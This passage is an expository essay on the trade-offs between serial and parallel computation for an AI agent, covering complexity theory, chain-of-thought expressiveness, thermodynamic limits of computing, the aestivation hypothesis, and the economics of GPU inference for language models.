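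Waiting for memory also reduces the value of serial speed. If fetching a number takes 100 billionths of a second, a processor that performs a billion steps a second loses 100 steps, and one that performs ten billion loses 1,000. A processor imitating ten others can fill some of the wait by switching between their tasks, but it can't do this on a single chain of dependent steps. An agent that wants serial speed therefore needs low-latency memory as well as a fast processor. The imitation argument also leaves out price. If one fast processor costs more than ten slow ones, an agent whose tasks divide easily should buy the slow ones.

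### What complexity theory proves and what it assumes

Amdahl's law applies to a particular program, and another program may do the same job in fewer sequential steps. Complexity theory is the study of the resources that problems require, including whether any method can solve a given problem in few sequential steps.

P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NC (short for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger) is the class of problems that many processors can solve in a number of rounds, or simultaneous steps, that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's size. The number of processors may grow as some power of the size itself. For a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square is 400, so an NC method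 might finish in a few hundred rounds. Adding a list of numbers is in NC because doubling the list adds only one round.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn and still finish in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC. Most researchers believe that some are not, and the main candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be turned into a case of it by a fast parallel translation. An NC method for one P-complete problem would therefore yield NC methods for everything in P. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, noted that algorithm designers had failed to find an NC method for any P-complete problem.

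The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to determine whether a given circuit of logic gates outputs 0 or 1 for a given list of inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, since each gate needs the results of earlier ones. Computer scientists have proved that this problem is P-complete, but they haven't proved that it lacks a shallow method, because they haven't proved that NC and P differ.

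Step-by-step simulation is a more familiar case. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every combination. Predicting a cell's colour many steps later is P-complete. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of an "inherently serial" problem, meaning one that lies outside NC if the usual conjecture is true.

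Parallel hardware can still help a great deal with such a problem. To find the colour of one cell after 1,000 steps, a program has to update every cell that could have influenced it, which takes a million updates. The depth is 1,000, so about a thousand processors can share the work. The program can also skip steps by storing answers in advance. To jump three steps at a time, it needs a table of the 128 possible patterns of seven cells, but jumping ten steps takes about two million patterns, and jumping thirty takes more than two billion billion. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in neural networks, where removing layers can require exponentially more width. "Inherently serial" therefore means that no practical number of processors is likely to make the depth tiny.

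Physical systems can be just as hard to predict. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that suitably arranged billiard balls can carry out any computation by bouncing off one another and walls. A method that could quickly predict where any set of balls would end up could also predict the result of any program. But most arrangements of balls don't compute anything, and many systems in physics have shortcuts. For example, we can use a formula to find the height of a falling stone after three seconds without calculating its position at each moment in between.

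A search over independent options, by contrast, can be split among processors. If a safe has a million possible combinations and an agent can test them all at once on a million copies of the lock, the search takes only as long as one test, plus a moment to report which lock opened. With 1,000 processors, each tests 1,000 combinations. A single processor 1,000 times as fast would finish in the same time, so the agent should buy whichever is cheaper. Neither helps much with a longer combination, because every extra digit multiplies the number of options by ten. In such problems, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the main difficulty is the number of options, and serial depth matters much less.

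### Puzzles that resist parallel attack

Cryptographers have tried to create problems that extra processors can't speed up. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until the solver has spent a certain amount of time computing. In the design that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. The solver squares a starting number, divides by the product and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder as many times as the maker has specified. The final remainder unlocks the message.

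With the primes 7 and 11, the product is 77. Starting from 2, the solver gets 4, then 16, then 25 (because 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77), then 9. Each remainder is the input to the next squaring, so a thousand processors can't divide the squarings among themselves.

The maker can take a shortcut because they know the two primes, 7 and 11. Squaring 2 a million times raises it to the power of 2^1,000,000. The maker can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, or 60, without changing the answer. That remainder is 16, and 2^16 leaves 9 after division by 77. The shortcut takes a few dozen multiplications instead of a million. In an example this small, anyone could notice that the remainders repeat every four squarings, but real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits.

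Nobody has proved that a solver without the primes has no shortcut. Parallel processors can speed up each squaring somewhat by dividing up the digits. They could also search for the primes, so the maker has to choose a product large enough that this search would take longer than the squarings. If it does, and there is no other shortcut, the time needed to open the message depends almost entirely on serial speed, and a machine that squares twice as fast opens it in half the time. The maker's shortcut also shows that knowing more can reduce the number of sequential steps a problem requires from a million to a few dozen.

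### How deep a language model can think

Most language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer can process all the tokens at once, but it needs the results of the layer below. A model with 96 layers must therefore run them one after another in each pass, whether the text is a sentence or a book.

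A model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's layers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage of 32,768 tokens. During training the whole passage is available, so a 96-layer model can process it in 96 layer-steps. Generating a passage of the same length takes 96 layer-steps per token, or 3,145,728 in total.

A single pass through a transformer is more limited than parallel computing in general. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a pass with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their gates may take majority votes and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably outside this class. A parallel computer can combine the shuffles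 in pairs and track a thousand of them in ten rounds, but more shuffles require more rounds, and a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, with each token depending on those before it. It lets the model store a result as text and use it in a later pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the benefit depends on how the length of this text grows with the length of the input. If it grows only as the logarithm, to about ten tokens for a 1,000-token input, the model gains little. Under standard conjectures, it still can't solve the general problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the text grows in proportion to the input, the model can solve more sequential problems.

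*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proved that *T* steps of chain of thought are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, because the model can write down the output of one gate per token and look up earlier outputs when it needs them. This works even if the model stores each number in only a few bits, although without a chain of thought such a model can't solve every problem in TC⁰. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought made transformers much more accurate on repeated squaring, the circuit value problem and combining shuffles, especially when they had few layers.

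The proofs about single passes concern a model of fixed size whose inputs grow without limit, so they can't be used to predict the input length at which a real model will fail. If each round of combining shuffles took two layers, 96 layers would allow 48 rounds, enough to handle more shuffles than any text will ever contain. When a real model gets the cups' positions wrong, it may be because training didn't produce weights that use the layers this way. Similarly, the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

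Liu and colleagues build on this work to propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computing. They apply it to simulation, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. Their proof for sequential decisions concerns problems that they constructed for the purpose. For mathematics, they argue that solving a school problem resembles evaluating a circuit, because each calculation uses earlier results. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the general circuit value problem is hard to parallelise due to circuits being arbitrarily deep, while a typical school problem takes only a handful of steps. They also cite experiments in which longer reasoning beat majority votes among shorter answers, which is more direct evidence about real questions.

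They acknowledge that the theory depends on the unproven conjecture that NC and P differ, and that it covers only the hardest cases of each problem. Cases in practice may be easier to divide, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They call for experiments that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computing on real tasks.

Taking many steps in sequence doesn't always add useful depth to a computation. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it gradually, often over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if each step uses a well-trained network limited to TC⁰ and the size of the output is fixed, even infinitely many steps can't take the model beyond that class. A faster processor would let an agent generate pictures sooner with such a model, but using the extra speed to run more steps wouldn't let it solve deeper problems.

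A chain of thought can also be longer than the depth of the task requires. Suppose a language model has to check fifty unrelated invoices. In a single chain of thought it would check them one after another, but fifty copies of the model could check one each and finish in about a fiftieth of the time. If each invoice instead started from the balance left by the previous one, a copy could still check the arithmetic on its own invoice, but it would need the earlier totals to know whether the balance was right. The copies could add those totals in pairs, as with the 1,024 numbers, which would take only about six rounds.

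## Physics: what speed costs in energy and distance

Work and depth measure a task in steps, regardless of how long each step takes. In physical machines, faster steps generally waste more energy. Distance also adds delay, because no signal travels faster than light.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must turn some minimum amount of energy into heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum applies only to operations that destroy information, such as setting a bit to 0 whatever its value was before. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that the laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so the difference between an old 0 and an old 1 has to survive somewhere. If it isn't kept in the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of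 molecules, which is heat.

Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is enough to erase about 350 billion billion bits.

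Some logical operations are exempt. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output always determines the input and no information is lost. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so a machine that keeps only the output has destroyed information.

*Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments that have confirmed Landauer's limit with optical tweezers, electrical circuits, nanomagnets and a single trapped ion. Working chips use far more energy. Intel's Xeon Phi, the paper's example, used about 1.4 × 10^−11 joules for each operation on a bit, or about five billion times the limit, without counting transfers to and from memory. The chip is now out of date, but a successor a thousand times as efficient would still use millions of times the minimum.

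### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. It first runs the calculation forwards and keeps every result. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the calculation backwards, undoing each result in turn. At the end the memory holds only the input and the answer. Omohundro mentions this method when discussing what hardware a self-improving AI would design for itself, because many people who have studied the question conclude that power would be its main limit.

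Bennett's method takes about twice as many operations as the original calculation, and a lot of memory. A computer can save memory by storing only a few intermediate states, or checkpoints, and recomputing the others when it needs them. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) reports that a computer with room for eight checkpoints can complete a chain of up to 128 steps and restore its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Each additional checkpoint doubles the maximum length of the chain but nearly triples the number of operations.

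Reversible operations have no minimum energy loss, but at any finite speed they lose some energy to something like friction. In adiabatic circuits, which charge and discharge their wires gradually, this loss comes from electrical resistance. Moving a charge *Q* through a wire of resistance *R* in time τ takes a current of *Q*/τ, which produces heat at a rate of (*Q*/τ)²*R*, for a total loss of *Q*²*R*/τ. Taking twice as long halves the loss. Erasing a bit involves a similar loss on top of Landauer's limit, and experiments have found the same dependence on time.

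### The best finishing time

Suppose a machine has to perform *N* operations one after another and finish in time *T*. Each operation then takes τ = *T*/*N*. Let each one lose energy *k*/τ, where *k* now stands for a constant of the device and no longer for Boltzmann's constant. Each operation loses *kN*/*T*, and all of them together lose

*kN*²/*T*.

Finishing in half the time doubles the energy lost. Doubling the number of steps without extending the deadline quadruples it, because there are twice as many steps and each has to run twice as fast, which doubles its loss.

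Let *p* be the price of energy and *d* the cost of each hour of delay, such as lost savings or a rival's lead. The agent's total cost is *pkN*²/*T* + *dT*. As *T* grows, the energy bill falls and the cost of delay rises. The total is lowest when a little more time would save exactly as much on energy as it would cost in delay, which happens when *pkN*²/*T*² = *d*. The best finishing time is therefore

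*T* = *N*√(*pk*/*d*).

For example, suppose a job loses 100 kilowatt-hours if it takes ten hours, and energy costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| Finishing time | Energy lost | Total cost if delay costs $1 an hour | Total cost if delay costs $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 50 kWh | $25 | $85 |
| 10 hours | 100 kWh | $20 | $50 |
| 5 hours | 200 kWh | $25 | $40 |
| 2.5 hours | 400 kWh | $42.50 | $50 |

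The best time is ten hours if delay costs $1 an hour, and five hours if it costs $4. In both cases the agent spends as much on energy as it loses through delay. Delay has to become four times as costly to justify twice the speed, so moderate urgency justifies only moderately faster hardware. The best time for a single step is √(*pk*/*d*), which doesn't depend on the length of the task. Under this formula, the best time is infinite if delay costs nothing.

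The same calculation shows why reversible computing suits a patient agent better than a hurried one. With plenty of memory, a computer can complete a chain of 128 steps and clear its intermediate results in 255 operations. With only eight checkpoints, Bennett's later, recursive method takes 2,187 operations. To meet the same deadline, the computer must perform each operation almost nine times as fast, and it loses about 74 times as much energy in total.

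Thumann and Soloveichik find that a computer with limited memory should sometimes erase a checkpoint even when it could avoid doing so. Suppose it has room for four checkpoints, and erasing one takes as much energy as eight reversible operations. If the computer erases each old checkpoint immediately, it uses nine units of energy per step, one to compute the new state and eight to erase the old one. It can instead advance four steps with nine reversible operations and then erase a single checkpoint, which uses 17 units, or 4.25 per step. Running faster increases the energy used by reversible operations but not the Landauer part of the energy used by erasure, so the advantage of avoiding erasure shrinks. On some devices, an erasure uses less energy than a reversible operation when the clock is fast enough. The computer should then erase everything as it goes, and extra memory for checkpoints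 would save no energy.

### Many slow machines

If the work can be divided evenly among *M* devices, each has only *N*/*M* operations to perform and can take *M* times as long over each. The total loss falls to

*kN*²/(*MT*).

With 100 devices, the job in the table would still take ten hours but lose 1 kilowatt-hour instead of 100. The agent could also use some of the saving to finish earlier. If delay costs $1 an hour, its best choice is to finish in one hour and lose 10 kilowatt-hours. It would then pay $1 for energy and $1 for delay, a tenth of the lowest total possible with a single device. Using *M* devices instead of one divides both the best finishing time and the resulting energy bill by √*M*.

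Konopik and colleagues compare an ideal serial computer, which speeds up as the problem grows, with an ideal parallel one, which adds processors. If both must meet the same deadline and lose most of their energy to friction, the parallel computer can use 100 times the energy to solve a problem 100 times as large, while the serial computer can use it to solve one only 10 times as large.

None of this helps with a chain of dependent steps, which has to run on one device at a time. Many tasks contain both kinds of work. Suppose *A* operations must happen in sequence and *B* can be divided among *M* devices. Dividing the available time between the two parts in the most efficient way gives a total loss of

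*k*(*A* + *B*/√*M*)²/*T*.

When 95 per cent of a job can be divided among devices, 100 devices lose 2.1 per cent as much energy as one device would lose doing the job in the same time. If the whole job were divisible, they would lose 1 per cent as much. Even with unlimited devices, the serial 5 per cent prevents the loss from falling below 0.25 per cent. Amdahl's law similarly limits the speed-up for this job to 20-fold, and the maximum energy saving is the square of that, 400-fold.

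As with speed, the best machine for such a job combines one fast processor with many slower ones. The loss is lowest when the fast processor, which does the serial work, runs √*M* times as fast as each of the others, or ten times as fast in this example.

Coordination takes energy as well as time. Konopik and colleagues consider a case in which every added processor requires a fixed number of extra operations. Each processor then has more work to do and must do it faster. This makes the parallel computer less efficient than the serial one on small problems, but it is more efficient on large problems as long as the total overhead grows more slowly than *N*^1.5.

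### Leakage, rent and better devices

So far we have ignored the energy that real devices leak whenever they are switched on, even if they are idle or running slowly. Suppose the single device in the table also leaks 10 kilowatts. Over ten hours it loses 100 kilowatt-hours to friction and another 100 to leakage. Taking twenty hours would reduce the friction loss to 50 but raise the leakage to 200, so even an agent with no deadline should run it at the ten-hour speed.

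Leakage greatly changes the case for parallel hardware. If each of 100 devices leaks 10 kilowatts, running them all for ten hours wastes 10,000 kilowatt-hours to save 99. The agent should instead run all 100 for six minutes, which would lose 200 kilowatt-hours, the same as running one device for ten hours. Dividing the work no longer saves energy, but it produces the answer a hundred times sooner.

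Rent has the same effect as leakage because the agent pays for each device by the hour. For divisible work, friction, leakage and rent determine how fast each device should run, and urgency determines how many devices to use. Adding devices doesn't speed up serial work, so an agent in a hurry has to run one device faster and accept the extra loss.

The constant *k* depends on the device and could become much smaller. Konopik and colleagues estimate it at 1.0 × 10^−20 joule-seconds for a single bit operation, based on the energy use of the Xeon Phi. With this value, friction uses more energy than Landauer's limit at just a few operations per second. They suggest that the lowest possible value may be Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^−34. At that value, a serial processor could perform about 10^13 operations per second before friction became noticeable next to Landauer's limit. The best experiment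 known, which used molecular magnets at about one kelvin, reached 1.1 × 10^−29.

If *k* falls by some factor, the best speed rises by the square root of that factor. Reducing *k* from the Xeon Phi's value to Planck's constant would make the best speed almost four million times as high at the same prices, though nobody has proposed a physical system that would reach that value. Serial speed therefore takes so much energy partly because of the limits of present devices, and an agent that could design better ones would probably use part of the gain to think faster.

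These estimates depend on a simple law that holds only for fairly slow operations. The Xeon Phi figure is calculated as if all of the chip's energy use came from friction, although slowing a real chip saves energy mainly by allowing a lower voltage. The law also leaves out the energy needed to move data, distribute the clock signal and keep bits in memory, as does Thumann and Soloveichik's model.

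### How far a signal can reach

Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, or ten centimetres in one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles per second. The processor can therefore get a reply within one cycle only from something less than five centimetres away, and the distance is shorter in practice because signals in wires travel more slowly than light.

Distance can make a faster processor useless for a chain of dependent steps. Suppose each step has to fetch a number from the far side of a machine one metre wide. The round trip takes at least 6.7 billionths of a second, so the chain can't exceed 150 million steps per second, however fast the processor is. In a building 100 metres wide, the maximum is 1.5 million steps per second. The agent can go faster only by moving the data closer or finding a method that needs fewer distant lookups.

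The faster a mind runs, the longer signals from its distant parts seem to take. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which a person would hardly notice. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast, the same delay would feel like more than 18 hours, and waiting for a reply would feel like a day and a half. Parts of such a mind on opposite sides of the planet would have to work independently for what felt like long periods. Doubling the speed of thought halves the distance a signal can cover in one step, and reduces the volume within reach to an eighth.

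An agent could respond by packing its processors more closely, but heat would then be harder to remove. A cube four times as wide has 64 times the volume but only 16 times the surface, so each processor inside can give off only a quarter as much heat. If every operation produces a fixed amount of heat, as erasing a bit does, the processors have to run at a quarter speed. Adiabatic processors need only slow to half speed, because they then perform half as many operations per second and each operation produces half as much heat. The larger cube therefore does 32 times as much work per second instead of 16. In both cases the agent gains total capacity but each processor slows down, so it would be better at work it can divide among processors and worse at a single long chain of dependent steps.

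Omohundro described a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for mechanical processors 400 billionths of a metre wide. Each would perform a billion calculations per second on 60 billionths of a watt. Ten billion of them would fit into about a cubic millimetre and use 600 watts, though they would probably have to be spread out more for cooling. The design exists only on paper. Its capacity would come from the number of processors, since each would be no faster than an ordinary chip.

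### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd asks what the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to do. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to a clearly different one. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the computer's mass were available as energy, the maximum would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

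This limit concerns the energy a computer contains and could in principle reuse, whereas the earlier calculations concern energy lost to friction. It applies equally to serial and parallel machines. If the computer divides its energy evenly among 1,000 logic gates, each gate can run at only a thousandth of the maximum speed, so the total number of operations per second stays the same. Dividing the energy differently changes which tasks the computer is good at.

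The computer's size determines how parallel it has to be. Lloyd compares the time a signal takes to cross the computer with the time an average bit takes to flip. At a volume of one litre, the computer could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, each flipping about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light would take a third of a billionth of a second to cross it, and in that time each bit could flip almost ten billion times. Distant parts would have to do a great deal of work between messages, so the computer would be highly parallel.

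Compressing the one-kilogram computer shortens the distance signals travel and makes the computation more serial, but it also reduces the memory. At the extreme, the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 metres. It could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but it would store only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, less than one 500-trillionth as many as before. According to Lloyd, the computation becomes entirely serial only at this point, because a signal would take about as long to go round the black hole as a bit would take to flip.

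Nobody could build either machine with known technology. The one-litre version would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees. Even if it made only one error per ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. The black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, and physicists don't know whether a black hole can compute. Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter, in which each atomic nucleus stores a bit that can flip about 10^15 times per second. A bit could flip about 330,000 times while light crossed ten centimetres of this matter, so this computer would also be highly parallel.

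Gravity may give parallel machines a further advantage. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation. If these limits are right, one kilogram of matter could perform about a million times as many operations per second in parallel as in sequence.

### An agent with no deadline

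A patient agent could save energy by waiting as well as by running slowly, because Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should therefore save its energy for the distant future. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, and offer it as an explanation of why we see no aliens.

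The faint radiation that fills space now has a temperature of about 3 kelvin. In their calculation, it falls to its final value, about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as today. The civilisation would still have to hurry at first to gather matter and energy before rivals or cosmic expansion put them out of reach, but it could then lie dormant while the universe cooled.

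A civilisation that ran as software could pause itself and experience the trillion-year wait as an instant, but it would still have to survive it. In this model the temperature falls by about one part in 20 billion each year, so an agent that wants to maximise its expected computation gains from waiting only if its yearly risk of losing everything is below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues expect a mature civilisation to have reduced such risks to a minimum, but one in 20 billion is an extremely demanding standard.

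Once awake, the civilisation would still do best to work slowly, because its waste heat would warm it above the temperature of space and each erasure would then use more energy. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so using a ten-thousandth of the power would lower the temperature to a tenth and allow ten times as many erasures from the same store of energy. If the civilisation filled a supercluster of galaxies, a message would take 326 million years to cross it. This delay would hardly affect a goal that each region could pursue separately, but a goal that required the whole civilisation to update its state before every step would allow only one step in hundreds of millions of years. Even at that rate, there would be time for about 10^25 steps before protons might decay.

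*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that a civilisation has no reason to wait for space to cool before computing. In its argument, the scarce resource is negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of memory at any time, whatever the temperature of space. For example, an engine running between a hot block and a cold block can power erasures and put the resulting disorder into the cold block until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the blocks are from that final state. The heat never has to go into space, so colder space wouldn't increase that number.

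Waiting would help if space were the only place to put the disorder. Bennett and colleagues accept that this could happen once a civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every temperature difference within it. It could then gain by waiting for the sky to cool before running an engine between its matter and space. Running the engine at every small drop in temperature would waste this opportunity, because halving the size of the drops would double the number of runs but quarter the yield of each, and so halve the total. Before it ran out of matter and temperature differences, a civilisation could enclose some of the radiation in a container and use it as a new reservoir. The cooling of the universe would therefore give it another reason to take control of more matter, but no reason to delay computing.

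The reply seems convincing as thermodynamics, because the original argument, like the calculation about waste heat, assumes that disorder has to go into space. But Bennett and colleagues had to build their own model of the effect, since the original paper didn't specify one. They also say it is unclear whether even the remaining reason to wait would hold under a more realistic account of the universe.

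A patient agent still has a reason to compute slowly, whenever it starts, because slower operations lose less energy to friction. Bennett and colleagues add that errors may limit how slowly it should run. If errors occur at a constant rate, a slower computer has to correct more of them for each operation it completes. Suppose correcting them takes energy *e* per second. An operation lasting τ then loses *k*/τ to friction and uses *e*τ to correct errors, and the total is lowest when τ = √(*k*/*e*). An agent that reduced its friction coefficient *k* to a quarter would therefore use the least energy per operation by running twice as fast, even if it had no deadline.

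## Chips and prices: what fast computing costs today

In ordinary processors, as in adiabatic circuits, faster steps use more energy. A chip's parts charge and discharge as its transistors switch, and the power this takes is roughly

*P* = *CV*²*f*,

where *C* is the capacitance that switches in each cycle (how much charge those parts hold per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency, or the number of cycles per second. A higher frequency also requires a higher voltage, because transistors switch faster when the voltage is higher. If the two rise in proportion, power rises with the cube of the frequency. A chip running twice as fast then draws eight times the power, and it uses four times the energy on the same job because it finishes in half the time. Under the friction formula for adiabatic circuits, it would use only twice as much.

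### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, chip makers avoided this problem by shrinking transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if a transistor's dimensions and voltage both shrink by 30 per cent. Its capacitance also falls by 30 per cent, and it can switch about 40 per cent faster. According to the formula, it then uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 million cycles per second in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004.

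By then the voltage had almost stopped falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, and designers had been lowering the threshold along with the supply voltage. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current leak through, and this leakage had become a large part of the power that chips used.

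If the voltage stays the same, shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed by 40 per cent doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Shrinking them without raising the clock speed still increases the heat by 40 per cent. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds by much. An Intel desktop processor from 2024 reaches 6.2 billion cycles per second in short bursts, only 1.6 times the clock speed of the Pentium 4 twenty years earlier.

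Serial speed has improved more than this because a modern core gets more done in each cycle. It predicts which instructions will come next and runs several at once if they don't depend on one another. These methods help less when every step needs the result of the one before.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to build more cores. If power rises with the cube of frequency, a core running at 80 per cent of full speed uses 51 per cent as much power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed, and together they do 60 per cent more work if the work can be divided. If it can't, the job takes 25 per cent longer than it would on one core at full speed.

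GPUs take this trade much further. A CPU core devotes much of its area to running one chain of instructions quickly, with large caches (small, fast memories) and circuits that predict what the program will do. A GPU devotes more of its area to arithmetic, and it switches to another task while one waits for memory. Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its clock runs below two billion cycles per second, so it performs more than 500,000 operations per cycle. It can use only one arithmetic unit at a time on a single chain of additions, and each addition takes about four cycles, so it completes less than half a billion additions per second, around a two-millionth of the chip's capacity. A fast CPU core can complete several billion per second.

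### Generating one token

Language models run mostly on GPUs because each layer consists largely of multiplications that can happen at the same time. A large model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, may take up hundreds of gigabytes. An H100 GPU has only about 50 megabytes of cache, so the weights are stored in separate memory next to the processor.

Each new token requires another pass through the model's layers. At each layer, the GPU reads the weights from memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far. It has to read all the weights again for the next token because the cache is too small to hold them.

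Suppose a model reads 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, and the GPU's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, about as much as a recent Nvidia GPU's. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 80 tokens per second. If each weight is one byte, a token requires about 200 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second finishes them in 0.05 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

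The GPU can use this idle capacity to serve other people. It reads a layer's weights once and applies them to the latest token in each of many conversations, which engineers call batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the simplest case with a formula. The time per token is whichever is longer, the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic for every user in the batch. In the example, the two are equal at 250 users. If the GPU costs $4 an hour to rent, the formula gives these results:

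| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 80 | $13.89 |
| 25 | 12.5 ms | 80 | $0.56 |
| 250 | 12.5 ms | 80 | $0.06 |
| 500 | 25 ms | 40 | $0.06 |

Up to 250 users can share the GPU without slowing each other down, and sharing lowers the cost for each of them. An agent that used the GPU alone would pay 250 times as much as it would if it shared with 249 others, for the same speed. If it had 250 separate problems to solve, it would do better to run a copy of itself on each.

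A prompt is cheaper to process than an answer is to generate because the model has all of the prompt's tokens from the start. The GPU can apply each weight to many of them at once, as it does when serving a batch of users. Erdil estimates that, at practical speeds, the GPU uses three to five times as much of its arithmetic capacity when processing prompts as when generating short-context answers.

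Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. This helps a single user more than a large batch, because different users' tokens need different weights. If each token uses one expert in eight, one user's token requires an eighth of the expert weights, but a batch of twenty users' tokens requires about 93 per cent of them.

The GPU also has to read some data separately for each conversation. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them again to produce each new token. For Mistral Large 2, which has 244 gigabytes of weights, Erdil puts these results at about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens they take up 36 gigabytes per conversation, so with more than about seven such conversations the GPU spends more time reading them than reading the weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the stored results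 alone costs about $6 per million new tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses them to about a sixth of the size. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, also attributes the growing cost of longer outputs to memory bandwidth. An agent that thinks at length therefore gains less from sharing a GPU than one that gives short answers.

### When more chips stop helping

A provider can shorten the reading time by dividing the weights among several GPUs, which all read their shares at once. But in every layer, the GPUs must stop several times to combine their partial results. These messages are small, so the time they take depends mostly on latency.

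In Erdil's simple model, each layer requires four exchanges, and with *N* GPUs each exchange takes 2(√*N* − 1) millionths of a second. If the 100-gigabyte model has 80 layers, the time per token in milliseconds is

12.5/*N* + 0.64(√*N* − 1).

| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 3.13 ms | 0.64 ms | 266 |
| 12 | 1.04 ms | 1.58 ms | 382 |
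| 16 | 0.78 ms | 1.92 ms | 370 |
| 64 | 0.20 ms | 4.48 ms | 214 |

A single chain of thought runs fastest on about twelve GPUs. Even an agent with unlimited money would not want to use 64, because they would be slower than four.

Erdil's full model adds the bandwidth of the links between GPUs. Larger batches require larger messages, so a provider must serve fewer users at once to reach high speeds, which raises the cost per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, one efficient arrangement uses eight H100s to give each of 58 users 61 tokens per second at $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens per second, with 48 GPUs serving one user. At the same rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $219 per million tokens, or 167 times as much for twice the speed. Most of the difference comes from serving only one user, and a provider could probably get close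 to the maximum speed for much less money by letting a few users share the GPUs.

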